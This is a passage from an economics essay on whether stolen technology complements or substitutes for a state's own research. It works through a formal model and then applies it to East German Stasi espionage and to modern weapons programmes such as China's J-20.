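Theft can also make absorption easier. A spy can look for the exact component that engineers at home can't get right, whereas a university publishes what its researchers find interesting. Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning implies that knowledge targeted this way takes less research to absorb. But the engineers need some expertise to know what they are missing, and they have to be able to tell the spy.

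Secrecy makes stolen knowledge harder to absorb. When it is unclear who in an organisation could use a piece of outside knowledge, Cohen and Levinthal recommend showing it to a broad range of people. But an intelligence service protecting a source has good reason to show stolen documents to as few people as possible. A state may therefore have the right experts and still fail to absorb what it has stolen, because the documents never reach them. This problem is smaller when a company does the stealing and its own engineers collect the material.

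A country that steals technology faces much the same danger of lockout. Its government might reasonably cut research while its spies are succeeding, and for some years it might lose nothing. By the time it noticed that its engineers no longer understood what the spies brought home, rebuilding their expertise could be slow and expensive. East Germany, whose spies supplied its industry with Western technology, is a more direct test of this than any survey of American firms.

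The prediction about spending is less secure than the prediction about value, because theft could make research more valuable to a state without leading the state to do more of it. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms do research to make a profit and do more when it becomes more profitable. But a government may fund laboratories for prestige, or cut their funding in a budget crisis, regardless of what its spies have stolen.

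The theory also allows for technology that needs very little absorbing. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation to spread faster when it is built into equipment than when its users need expertise of their own, and gave user-friendly computers as an example. An office could benefit greatly from such a computer without employing anyone who could design one. Similarly, a thief who takes a working machine may face a δ close to 0 for operating it but a much higher δ for building the next model.

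## What "substitute" and "complement" can mean, with a worked model

Calling theft and domestic research complements can mean any of three things. The necessity claim is that theft is useless to a state that does no research. The value claim is that a state gains more from theft the more research it does. The spending claim is that a state does more research when theft becomes easier. Economists who study innovation usually mean the value claim. Textbooks on consumer demand call two goods complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, which is closer to the spending claim. Cohen and Levinthal argued for a version of the spending claim when they showed that leaks may encourage research across an industry. Their theory also suggests the other two claims, so it's easy to take evidence for one as evidence for all three.

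### Value and necessity

Cassiman and Veugelers (2002), in *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*, studied firms that do research, buy technology from outside, or do both. They treat each activity as a switch that is on or off, and ask whether switching one on adds more when the other is already on. With theft in place of buying, research and theft are complements if

(both) − (theft only) ≥ (research only) − (neither)

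where each bracket stands for the state's capability in that situation. The left side is what research adds for a state that steals, and the right side is what it adds for a state that doesn't. If the left side is smaller, the two are substitutes. If the sides are equal, neither activity affects the value of the other.

Suppose the state steals 2 units of technology and does either 0 or 1 unit of research. The table shows the state's capability under four assumptions about how the stolen technology combines with research.

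| Stolen technology | Neither | Theft only | Research only | Both | Research adds, without theft | Research adds, with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates the research | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds to the research | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Is partly usable without research | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Is unusable without research | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the top row, the state steals some of what its own researchers would have discovered, so research and theft are substitutes. When stolen technology simply adds to what research produces, as in the appropriation model, neither research nor theft changes the value of the other.

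The row for partly usable technology shows that the value claim can hold without the necessity claim. It uses Grünfeld's formula, under which a state with no research can use 30% of what it steals and a state with 1 unit of research can use 65%. Theft is therefore worth 0.6 to the state with no research and 1.3 to the state with 1 unit. Research more than doubles the value of theft, but the state with no research still has good reason to steal.

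The necessity claim can also be true of a state to which the value claim no longer applies. Suppose a stolen design is useless until one competent team has studied it, and that any such team can extract everything it contains. Once a state has one team, hiring a second would add nothing to what it gains from the theft. So proof that some research was essential would not show that a large research programme makes theft more valuable than a small one does.

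The value claim works in both directions, so if a state's research makes theft more valuable, theft must also make its research more valuable. In the bottom row, research raises the value of theft from 0 to 2, and theft raises the value of research from 1 to 3. Both increases are 2 because both comparisons use the same four numbers.

The table compares capabilities as if research and theft cost nothing, so none of this determines what the state will spend. The spending claim depends on what research and theft cost and who pays for them.

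### When one budget pays for both

An invented example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, shows how much this matters. A state divides 1 unit of money between its own research r and theft effort s, so r + s = 1. The rival's knowledge X is 4, and theft succeeds with probability p = s/(s+d), where d is the rival's security. The state wants to maximize its average capability.

In the additive version, that capability is

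r + pX

In the absorptive version, the state can use only a fraction r of what it steals, up to all of it when r reaches 1. Its capability is then

r + r × pX

A state that spends everything on research reaches a capability of 1 in either version. A state that spends everything on theft gets nothing in the absorptive version, so the necessity and value claims both hold there.

In the additive version, the best theft effort is s = √(dX) − d, by the rule from the appropriation model. When d is 1, theft effort is √4 − 1 = 1, so the state does no research, steals successfully half the time and has an average capability of 2. When d is 2, theft effort is √8 − 2 = 0.83, which leaves 0.17 for research.

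The state loses more by giving up research in the absorptive version. Each unit of research produces one unit of the state's own technology and makes pX units of stolen technology usable on average, so moving a unit from research to theft loses 1 + pX. The move also raises the chance that theft succeeds, but the state can use only the fraction r of the prize, so the gain is r × dX/(s+d)². With X at 4, the loss and gain are equal when s = √(0.8 × d × (d+1)) − d. Theft effort s is then 0.26 when d is 1 and 0.19 when d is 2.

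| Version | Security d | Theft effort s | Chance of success p | Own research r | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Additive | 2 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| Absorptive | 1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| Absorptive | 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

At a security of 1, the additive state spends nothing on research, while the absorptive state spends nearly three quarters of its money on it. The absorptive state also gains much less from stealing, ending up 0.35 above what research alone would have given it, compared with 1 for the additive state.

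But in both cases, the thief does less research when security falls from 2 to 1 and theft becomes easier. The absorptive state cuts its research from 0.81 to 0.74, even though the value claim is true of it by construction. So the value claim does not imply the spending claim.

This happens because the state has only 1 unit of money to divide between research and theft, so it can't buy more of both. Easier theft makes the absorptive state's research more valuable, because its researchers have more stolen technology to use, but it raises the value of another unit of theft effort by more.

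As in the appropriation model, the effect reverses when security is very weak. When d rises from 0.25 to 0.5, research falls from 0.25 to 0.09 in the additive version and from 0.75 to 0.73 in the absorptive one. In both versions, the state stops stealing once d reaches 4, so better security increases its research over most of the range in which theft is worthwhile.

### When research has its own budget

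Now suppose an intelligence service has its own budget and always spends 1 unit on theft. Its chance of success is 1/2 when security is 1 and 1/3 when security is 2. A science ministry takes that chance as given and chooses how much research to fund, maximising the value of capability minus the cost of the research. An amount r of research costs 2r², so doubling research quadruples the cost, as might happen if good researchers are scarce.

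In the absorptive version, another unit of research is worth 1 + 4p and costs 4r. The ministry should expand research until the two are equal, at r = (1 + 4p)/4. Research is 0.75 when the chance of success is 1/2 and 0.58 when it is 1/3, so better security now reduces the thief's research and the spending claim is true. Better security increased research under the shared budget because the money came from a different source, even though the technology was the same.

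In the additive version, another unit of research is worth 1 no matter how successful the spies are, so the ministry pays for 0.25 units in either case.

That result assumes that every unit of capability is worth as much as the one before, which is often unrealistic. A state that already has an excellent radar gains less from a slight improvement than a state whose radar barely works. The model can allow for this by valuing capability by its natural logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. In the additive version, another unit of research is then worth 1/(r + 4p), and the ministry chooses r so that this equals 4r. Research is 0.12 when the chance of success is 1/2 and 0.17 when it is 1/3. Theft and research are now substitutes even though they don't share a budget, because a state with plenty of stolen technology gains less from additional capability, whatever its source.

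A fair comparison of the absorptive and additive states needs the same assumption for both about whether additional capability has diminishing value. The next table gives research for each state under both assumptions.

| Version | How the ministry values capability | Research when p = 1/2 | Research when p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Every unit equally | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Additive | By its logarithm | 0.12 | 0.17 |
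| Absorptive | Every unit equally | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Absorptive | By its logarithm | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the absorptive version, if the value the state places on capability is logarithmic, the spies' success has no effect on how much research it does. More successful theft makes research more productive, but it also gives the state more capability, which makes further capability less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the value of further capability fell even faster, easier theft would reduce the state's research.

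The extreme case is a government that wants a fixed level of capability and no more, say 1.5 units, perhaps to match a neighbour. In the absorptive version it needs r = 1.5/(1 + 4p), which is 0.50 when the chance of success is 1/2 and 0.64 when it is 1/3. This government can't use stolen technology without researchers, and theft makes each researcher more valuable. It still does less research when theft is easier, because it needs fewer researchers to reach its target. Separate budgets are therefore not enough to make the spending claim true, because the state must also want more capability than theft already gives it.

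So far the ministry has chosen how much research to do before knowing whether the theft would succeed. The differences are larger if it can choose afterwards. In the additive version with logarithms, it does 0.50 units of research after a failed theft and 0.06 after a successful one. In the absorptive version where it values every unit equally, it does 0.25 units after a failure and 1 after a success, which is enough to use everything it has stolen. A government whose spies have just delivered a copy of a leading AI model faces the same choice. It might do almost no research, or four times as much as it would have done had the theft failed, depending on how hard the model is to use and how much the government values further gains.

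### Rivals and the kind of research

The state in the example steals from a rival that never steals back. When each side learns from the other, they can do less research even as the value claim holds more strongly. Grünfeld varied how much a unit of research helps a firm absorb its competitor's work. In a large market, each of two identical firms does 12.97 units of research when the help is slight (k = 0.1) and 5.73 units when it is substantial (k = 2), compared with 8 if nothing leaks. A state might also do less research if it expected its rival to obtain everything its laboratories discovered.

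The variable r also covers both inventing and learning to use what others have invented, and Bae's model has these two moving in opposite directions. Total research fell in that model, but Grünfeld describes a similar one by Anna Hammerschmidt in which more leakage may raise spending on absorption enough to increase the total. A state's total research budget would show only the net change.

The gain from theft may also shrink as the thief catches up. Aghion and Jaravel describe growth as the sum of what a country gains by inventing and what it gains by copying, with the gain from copying proportional to its distance from the frontier. A country half as productive as the frontier could double its productivity by copying everything, but one at 90% of the frontier could gain only 11%. A successful thief may therefore turn to research after some years because little is left to steal. An observer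 who saw research rise after theft could mistake this for evidence that theft had made research more valuable.

### What evidence would tell the claims apart

If a state steals a major technology and then cuts its research budget, the cut is evidence against the spending claim in that state's circumstances. It is little evidence about whether the state needs its remaining researchers to use the stolen technology, because the absorptive state with a shared budget also does less research when theft becomes easier, and so does the government with a fixed target. Rising research is equally weak evidence for absorptive capacity, since a state may expand its laboratories because it is richer, more frightened or closer to the frontier.

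To test the necessity claim, one would look for states or organisations that obtained a technology while doing almost no related research. If some of them made good use of it, the claim is false for that technology. Failures would be harder to interpret, because a state without researchers often lacks factories, money and equipment too. The best comparison would be between two thieves with similar resources that differed mainly in expertise.

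Testing the value claim requires evidence about results rather than spending, specifically whether states, or industries within a state, gained more from similar thefts when they were doing more research. Cassiman and Veugelers examined the equivalent question for Belgian manufacturers, using a 1993 survey. Firms that both did research and acquired outside technology earned 20.5% of their sales from new or substantially improved products, about 7 percentage points more than firms that did only one or neither. The difference passed their test for complements. But only 6% of the firms acquired outside technology without doing research, and another 6% did neither, so two of the four groups in the comparison were very small. The firms also acquired technology by licensing it, contracting for it, buying other companies or hiring skilled staff, and a thief lacks most of the help that comes with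 those methods.

Finding that states which steal a lot also do a lot of research would not show that the two are complements. A government that decides to catch up in semiconductors may fund both spies and laboratories, even if neither helps the other. Cassiman and Veugelers note that a positive correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for two activities to be complements. In their data, the correlation between doing research and buying technology disappeared once they allowed for differences between firms, such as reliance on basic science.

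Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, showed that unobserved differences in what firms gain from each practice can bias several common tests in the same direction, so even agreement among the tests may be weak evidence. Their solution is to find something observable that changes the costs or returns of a practice but is unrelated to those differences. For theft, this might be an informant's retirement or a new lock on the rival's filing cabinets, as long as it was unrelated to how well the thief's laboratories were doing.

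Such an event could test the spending claim, but the investigator would also have to know whether theft and research share a budget. Cassiman and Veugelers compared firms by how well they could protect their inventions through secrecy, a head start or complexity. They assumed that this protection directly encourages only a firm's own research, so if better-protected firms also tend to buy more outside technology, the two activities are probably complements. They found that these firms do tend to buy more. For theft, the investigator could similarly check whether the thief's research falls when the rival improves its security. With separate budgets, the absorptive model predicts that it falls if the state values every unit of capability equally. With one budget, research rises, and the test would wrongly classify complements as substitutes because it assumes that doing more of one activity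 doesn't force the state to do less of the other.

A state's research may also respond to knowledge it didn't steal, as firms respond to knowledge from outside their industry in an extension of the model by Leahy and Neary. If a country's spying and its universities' collections of foreign journals both improved in the same decade, the journals might have caused a rise in research.

The answer can even depend on whether gains are measured in units or percentages. Suppose theft brings in 2 units of technology on average, and compare a state doing 0.2 units of research with one doing 0.6. In the absorptive version, theft raises their capabilities from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 1.8. The state with more research gains three times as many units, but both triple their capability. An economist who measured percentage growth would find that research made no difference to the gains from theft, although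 a state with no research would have gained nothing. In the additive version, both states gain 2 units, but capability grows elevenfold in the state with less research and a little over fourfold in the other. Measured in percentages, theft would appear to help most where research is weakest.

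## East Germany: what industrial espionage did to productivity and research

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries, and East Germany used spies to get much of what it couldn't buy. Its Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, recruited informants in West German companies and universities. Many were mid-level engineers who photographed or copied whatever documents reached them at work. Western intelligence services did little industrial spying in return, so the East German case is close to the earlier models, in which a thief steals from a rival that never steals back.

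The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch catalogued what its informants sent, and the catalogue survived the collapse of the state by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry. Some of the figures below come from two earlier versions with the same title, a preliminary draft from 2016 and a working paper from 2017.

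### From stolen documents to productivity

The catalogue lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989. For each one, Stasi evaluators recorded the date, the informant's code name and a few keywords. According to Glitz and Meyersson's working paper (2017), half of the nearly 3,000 informants delivered four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington, code-named Froebel, delivered 5,344.

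Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to sort the items into 16 industrial sectors. They assigned items with the keyword "microelectronics" to electronics, for example, and items with "epoxy resin" to chemicals, plastics and electronics at once. Nearly a fifth of the items had no keyword linked to any sector. Computers and electronics received about 100,000 items, three times as many as chemicals, the next largest sector.

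The measure of success was total factor productivity, the part of a sector's output that its workers and equipment don't explain. A factory raises its total factor productivity when it makes more radios with the same staff and machines, perhaps by using a better method. Published East German statistics were often propaganda, so the output figures come from a reconstruction based on confidential internal records. By the working paper's estimates, West German industry was 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

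For each sector, Glitz and Meyersson divided the number of items that arrived over three years by the sector's output, then tested whether West Germany's productivity lead shrank over the next three years. They allowed for lasting differences between sectors, changes that affected all sectors at once, the size of the initial lead, and both countries' patenting. In the appendix to the published paper, they report that one more item per million euros of output reduced the ratio of West German to East German productivity by 4 to 5%, depending on their assumptions about equipment. The average sector received about one and a half items per million euros.

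This could be misleading if the Stasi chose its targets based on how it expected industries to develop. Spying would look less useful than it was if the Stasi sent more spies into industries where it expected West Germany to pull ahead, and more useful than it was if it favoured East German industries that were about to catch up anyway. A burst of West German invention could also widen West Germany's lead and give informants more to steal.

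Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by looking for changes in the flow of documents that were unrelated to the Stasi's plans for an industry. They used informants who were already active in 1970, because an engineer the Stasi had recruited at a chemical company in the 1960s couldn't easily move to a computer company when priorities changed in 1980. They predicted each sector's later supply of documents from what these informants sent in 1970 and how much the group as a whole sent in later years.

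Glitz and Meyersson also used the departures of informants as a test. When someone who had been sending more than 20 items a year retired, lost a job or came under suspicion, the sector lost that supply. An informant's retirement is close to the ideal test from the previous section. Departures would be a poor test if West German counterintelligence caught more spies in the industries that were advancing fastest, but they found no sign of this.

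Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison, at 5 to 8% per item for the 1970 informants and 11 to 12% for the dropouts. These estimates are also less certain. With only 16 sectors, ordinary tests can overstate significance, and neither result is significant at the 5% level under a stricter test. Still, East German spying had no clear relation to West Germany's productivity relative to 18 other developed countries, which is reassuring because those countries received none of the documents.

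The published paper concludes that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. If East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry, as the working paper's figures imply, it would have been about 30% as productive without espionage. By these estimates, espionage raised East German productivity substantially but closed only a small part of the gap with West Germany.

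The published estimate of 13.3% is higher than the equivalent figure in the working paper, which is about 6%. The working paper's calculation assumed that East Germany would have done more research of its own if it had stolen nothing. The published estimate probably leaves out this response, because the published simulations for individual sectors use an equation that doesn't include it. But leaving it out can explain only part of the difference, since the working paper's figure would still have been about 8% without it.

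Leaving out electronics barely changes the effect on total factor productivity in the working paper. In the published appendix, however, it cuts the effect on output per worker by about a third and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The conclusion that spying helped East German industry is therefore better supported for computers and electronics than for industry in general.

Most of what the spies sent seems to have been useless. From 1980, the Stasi graded many items for quality and rated fewer than 3% of them as very valuable. These items had by far the largest estimated effect. Items with low grades also appear to have helped, while those with middle grades did not, so the evaluators may not have been good at judging what a factory could use.

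The espionage did not measurably slow West German productivity growth. The two countries' companies sold mostly in separate markets, so an East German factory could use a stolen method without taking the inventor's customers. This supports the earlier objection to treating stolen technology like stolen grain, at least when the thief and the owner don't compete.

### Which sectors gained most from each item

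If absorption takes skill, the same document should be worth more to an industry that is already competent. Glitz and Meyersson tested something close to this by dividing the data into quarters by how far East Germany lagged behind West Germany. They found that gains were particularly large near the West German technological frontier, and the published paper keeps this finding. The detailed figures here are from the working paper.

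| East Germany's distance from West Germany | Effect of one more item per million euros on the log of West Germany's lead |
|---|---|
| Closest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Farthest quarter | −0.032 (not distinguishable from zero) |

A piece of stolen information was worth about twelve times as much in the quarter of sectors closest to West German technology as in the quarter farthest from it. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use Western technology, and they conclude that successful espionage requires enough absorptive capacity. The pattern counts against the additive model, which predicts the largest percentage gains in the weakest sectors, and against the idea that countries gain most from copying when they are far behind.

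But sectors close to the frontier didn't necessarily do much research. On the averages in the published appendix, the four closest sectors were energy and water supply, coking and petroleum, mining, and food and tobacco. In energy and water, the estimates put East Germany ahead. These four sectors produced between 0.02 and 0.08 patent applications per million euros of output, compared with 1.68 in computers and electronics. Computers and electronics was in the quarter of sectors farthest from the frontier, but it applied for more patents relative to its output than its West German counterpart did.

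So a larger research programme probably doesn't explain why an item was more useful in a refinery than in a computer factory. Refineries in the two countries may have had similar equipment, so that a better process could be used immediately. The result fits Cohen and Levinthal's claim that manufacturing experience builds absorptive capacity, but it gives little support to the claim that a state gains more from theft the more research it does.

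Diminishing returns are another, simpler explanation. The closest sectors received only about 0.2 items per million euros of output, while electronics received more than 5. If the first few documents on a subject are the most useful and later ones mostly repeat them, an extra item will look more valuable wherever spies have sent fewer. Glitz and Meyersson's quarters can't separate this effect from a difference in skill.

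The comparison also measures the effect of one more item, and total gains may have been quite different. Multiplying the working paper's effects by the average supply gives a gain of roughly 8% over three years for the closest sectors and 17% for electronics, though the second figure is very uncertain. West German electronics was about five times as productive as East German electronics in 1989, and in the working paper's simulation it would have been more than six and a half times as productive without espionage. A government deciding where to send its spies could reasonably have chosen electronics even though each additional item had a smaller effect there.

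### What happened to East German research

Glitz and Meyersson stated in the abstract of their preliminary draft (2016) that espionage had crowded out ordinary research. The published abstract omits this claim, but the result is still in the online appendix, and it became stronger between versions.

| Version | Change in later East German patent applications per million euros, for one more item per million euros |
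|---|---|
| 2016 draft | −0.101 |
| 2017 working paper | −0.115 |
| Published appendix | −0.144 |
| Published appendix, using informants active in 1970 | −0.236 |
| Published appendix, using informants who dropped out | −0.620 |

The effect is large compared with the East German industry average of about 0.31 applications per million euros. Two of the three published estimates pass the stricter test, but the one that uses the dropouts is too imprecise to do so. In the working paper, East German spying had no effect on West German patenting, which suggests that the effect came from something in East Germany itself.

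Glitz and Meyersson wanted to measure research but had to use patents, because nobody has consistent figures for research spending by sector in both countries over the whole period. A patent application records only an invention that someone believes is new, while own research, r, also includes the work of understanding what others have invented.

East Germany belonged to the World Intellectual Property Organization, which oversees international patent agreements, and followed its standards of novelty, so a copied machine did not count as new. Engineers who spent three years working out how an American computer functioned could have done difficult and useful research without producing anything they could patent. If spying moved engineers from inventing to copying, patent applications would fall even if the number of engineers and their budget stayed the same.

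Secrecy could have had a similar effect. A patent application describes how an invention works, so an official protecting an informant at Siemens would have had reason to stop a factory from patenting a device that resembled Siemens's. The factory might also have improved the stolen design and kept the improvements secret.

Glitz and Meyersson have some evidence that patents tracked research. In East German records for the late 1980s, the number of university-educated research staff had a correlation of 0.976 with patent applications. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because a large electronics enterprise naturally has more researchers and more patents than a small furniture maker. It doesn't show whether an enterprise cut its research staff when the Stasi started sending it more documents.

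The Stasi's accounts provide more direct evidence. In them, the agency credited industrial espionage with saving the economy about 75 million East German marks in research costs. The Stasi had good reason to exaggerate its usefulness, but it is unlikely to have claimed this saving unless its superiors saw reducing research costs as one purpose of the spying. Overall, the evidence suggests that espionage probably reduced inventing in East Germany. It is much less clear whether it reduced research as a whole, including the research needed to copy.

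A fall in research would be consistent with the finding that skilled sectors made better use of stolen documents. Both could happen in the worked model, usually because theft and research shared a budget, but that is unlikely to be the reason in East Germany. At the end of the 1980s, the whole foreign intelligence branch had an annual operating budget of about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks, while the working paper put the benefit of industrial espionage in 1988 at 4.6 billion euros. Even if that estimate is several times too high, espionage cost too little to leave research short of money.

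Engineers' time was probably scarcer. The optics and electronics manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi office on its premises and, like other enterprises, sent the agency lists of the technology it wanted. Engineers who could have been inventing had to write those lists, study what came back and adapt it to East German materials and machines. This is the shift from inventing to exploiting in Bae's model.

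In the short run, stolen documents seem to have raised East Germany's productivity far more than the patents it gave up would have. The working paper estimates how productive East Germany would have been without espionage, first with its actual patenting and then with the additional patenting that the crowding-out result implies. The additional patenting would have offset only about a quarter of the productivity lost without espionage. These estimates would miss any damage from reduced patenting that took longer than a few years to appear.

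### The inventors after 1990

Reunification ended the supply of stolen documents and exposed East German engineers to Western competition. Hünermund and Hipp (2024) studied 25,218 inventors from East Germany and found that those in fields supplied by Stasi espionage were more likely to go on inventing after 1990. If years of copying had left them unable to do original work, they should have been less likely to continue.

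This is evidence against the harshest view of copying, that it ruins the people who do it. An engineer who spent years taking apart IBM's machines knows a lot about how IBM designs them, and that knowledge would have been unusually marketable in a reunified Germany. The evidence also fits the idea that using stolen technology is a form of research and maintains research skills, even when it produces few patents.

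Other explanations are possible. The Stasi concentrated on electronics and similar fields, where demand for engineers was strong in the 1990s, so these inventors might have done just as well without stolen documents. East Germany may also have sent its most able graduates into the fields that its leaders and spies cared about most. The study also covers only people who had already become inventors, so if espionage led an enterprise to hire fewer researchers, the people it never hired would not be among the 25,218.

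Individuals' skills may also have outlasted those of the enterprises that employed them. An engineer could move to a Western company that had the colleagues, equipment and customers the old employer lacked. Glitz and Meyersson raise the possibility that dependence on espionage contributed to the poor performance of East German industry after reunification, but they leave the question open. A country's researchers could remain capable while its companies, having relied on spies to tell them what to build, are unable to compete.

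### The computer and the chip

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files for *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), judged its scientific espionage a failure. She argued that spying depends on secrecy while science depends on openness, and that East German innovation suffered as the state put more into stealing technology and less into creating it. Glitz and Meyersson agree that innovation suffered, but they use a different standard and consider the programme a success because productivity was higher than it would have been without the spies. East Germany's leaders had decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, and the programme clearly failed to achieve that goal.

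The early results were impressive. By 1970, East German specialists had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, the most sought-after mainframe of the 1960s. By 1973, the Dresden enterprise Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. This required competent engineers, so theft didn't replace research altogether. But the engineers could start from a working machine and didn't have to discover which design was worth building.

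The one-megabit memory chip project went less well. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples. An informant code-named Zelter supplied information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits in May 1988, and another, Joker, obtained the technology for the chip itself that September. The Stasi recorded the request as only partly fulfilled. In an article excerpted by OODA Loop, a website on technology and security, Macrakis says that espionage stalled in these years because advanced chips were orders of magnitude more demanding than the earlier projects.

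Both projects had skilled people and stolen technology, and one of the country's most capable enterprises supported the chip project. Their results probably differed because engineers could learn much more from a sample computer than from a sample chip. Engineers can take a mainframe apart, trace its circuits and replace a part they can't make with a cruder one that does the same job. A memory chip's features are far too small for that kind of improvisation, and most of the difficulty is in a long manufacturing process in which a small error at any step can ruin the product. A thief who has the chip still has to recreate that process, so δ in the absorption model was much higher for the chip than for the computer.

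More research might not have saved the project, though. Chip factories need specialised machines and very pure materials, which Western export controls were meant to keep out of East Germany, and good researchers can't make up for missing machines. The chip is therefore evidence that stolen technology can be of limited use even to a thief with considerable research ability, but we can't tell from it how much more ability would have been enough.

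The pace of the industry made things worse. Robotron could start copying a computer only after IBM had finished it, and by the time Robotron could manufacture the copy, IBM was developing the next one. "It's a way to keep up," Meyersson said in the same article. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." Even with East Germany's enormous supply of stolen documents, its electronics industry fell further behind between 1972 and 1989.

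## Weapons programmes and the choice of espionage targets

East Germany's failure with the one-megabit chip may have been particular to a small country cut off from Western suppliers. But in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that, at least for advanced weapons, such trouble is now normal even for a thief as large and well connected as China. They are responding to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea that a country behind the frontier has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can copy what others paid to discover. In terms of the absorption model, they claim that δ, the difficulty of absorption, has risen from low for the best weapons of 1900 to high for the best weapons today.

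### Why weapons became harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli's argument starts from the growing complexity of combat aircraft. An aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s and 300,000 by the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the American F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Because the components have to work together, the number of ways an aircraft can go wrong rises much faster than the number of components. Small errors also matter more. On the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could make the plane easier to detect by radar.

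Engineers find such faults by building, testing and adjusting, and they leave much of what they learn unrecorded. The United States discovered this when it needed more Fogbank, a material it had made for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived and almost everyone who understood it had left, so making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. A foreign thief with the same files would probably have done no better. Recruiting one insider wouldn't help much either, because no single engineer knows how to build a modern weapon such as the F-35, which more than 6,000 engineers worked on.

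Gilli and Gilli conclude that a state can copy a modern weapon only if its own laboratories, test sites, factories and workforce are already close to those of the state that developed it. General industrial strength used to be enough. During the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce started making aircraft engines and within a year was delivering a powerful and reliable one. They argue that building a stealth fighter now takes skills so specialised that a country can't borrow them from its civilian industries, or even its naval shipyards.

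One of their examples suggests that a thief may lack equipment rather than research. During the Cold War, the Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them, and, as with the East German chip, expertise couldn't make up for that.

### The battleship and the stealth fighter

To test their argument, Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers that each tried to match the best weapon of its day. In 1906, Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany had been building its own warships for little more than a decade, yet it copied the *Dreadnought* within three to five years, and some of its equipment was better than Britain's. According to figures Gilli and Gilli cite, 2.45% of British shells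 and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its target was the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. China had far more foreign help than Germany. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and bought foreign engines and radars to study.

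The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22. Its shape made it easier to detect from the side and rear, and its engines were too weak. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and an engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three of the four J-20s that performed at an air show in November 2018 used Russian engines.

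Gilli and Gilli attribute the different outcomes to the greater complexity of modern weapons. But Germany may have succeeded because its industry was already strong. Six inches of armour from the German company Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches from a British manufacturer, and Germany's superior chemical industry helped it develop better propellants for its shells. By contrast, China in the 1990s had built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. On either explanation, the copier needed considerable ability of its own, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. Only Gilli and Gilli's explanation implies that this ability matters more now than it did a century ago.

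Germany is also an odd choice for a study of theft because its navy ignored the intelligence it received about the *Dreadnought* and kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. It caught up mainly through the work of German companies, so we can't use the case to judge how useful stolen plans were at the time.

China did steal technology on a huge scale, but the comparison with the United States is a poor measure of how much the theft helped. The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, as long as the F-22. Each J-20 cost between $100 million and $120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. Gilli and Gilli put this saving at 14 to 20%, although the prices they quote imply 16 to 30%. They find it unimpressive for the country that relies most on espionage. But China started with a backward aircraft industry, while the United States already had the world's best. If China would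 have needed 35 years without foreign technology, then theft and purchases together saved it 15 years. Judging the J-20 fairly would require the kind of estimate that Glitz and Meyersson made for East Germany.

The political scientists Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) soon objected to the article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that closer links with the commercial sector could make them increasingly "lootable". Gilli and Gilli answer that commercial products don't have to hide from radar or work at twice the speed of sound, so the companies that make them never learn to solve those problems. This is persuasive for jet engines and stealth coatings, but less so for a technology in which commercial companies lead and armed forces use much the same product as everyone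 else.

In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli said the most common objection was that a state that is determined enough will find a way. He replied that some production techniques take many years to master, however much a government wants them, and that China had been working on this type of jet engine since the 1980s. He also said that copying had become much harder but not impossible, and that a state is much better off with foreign designs than without them.

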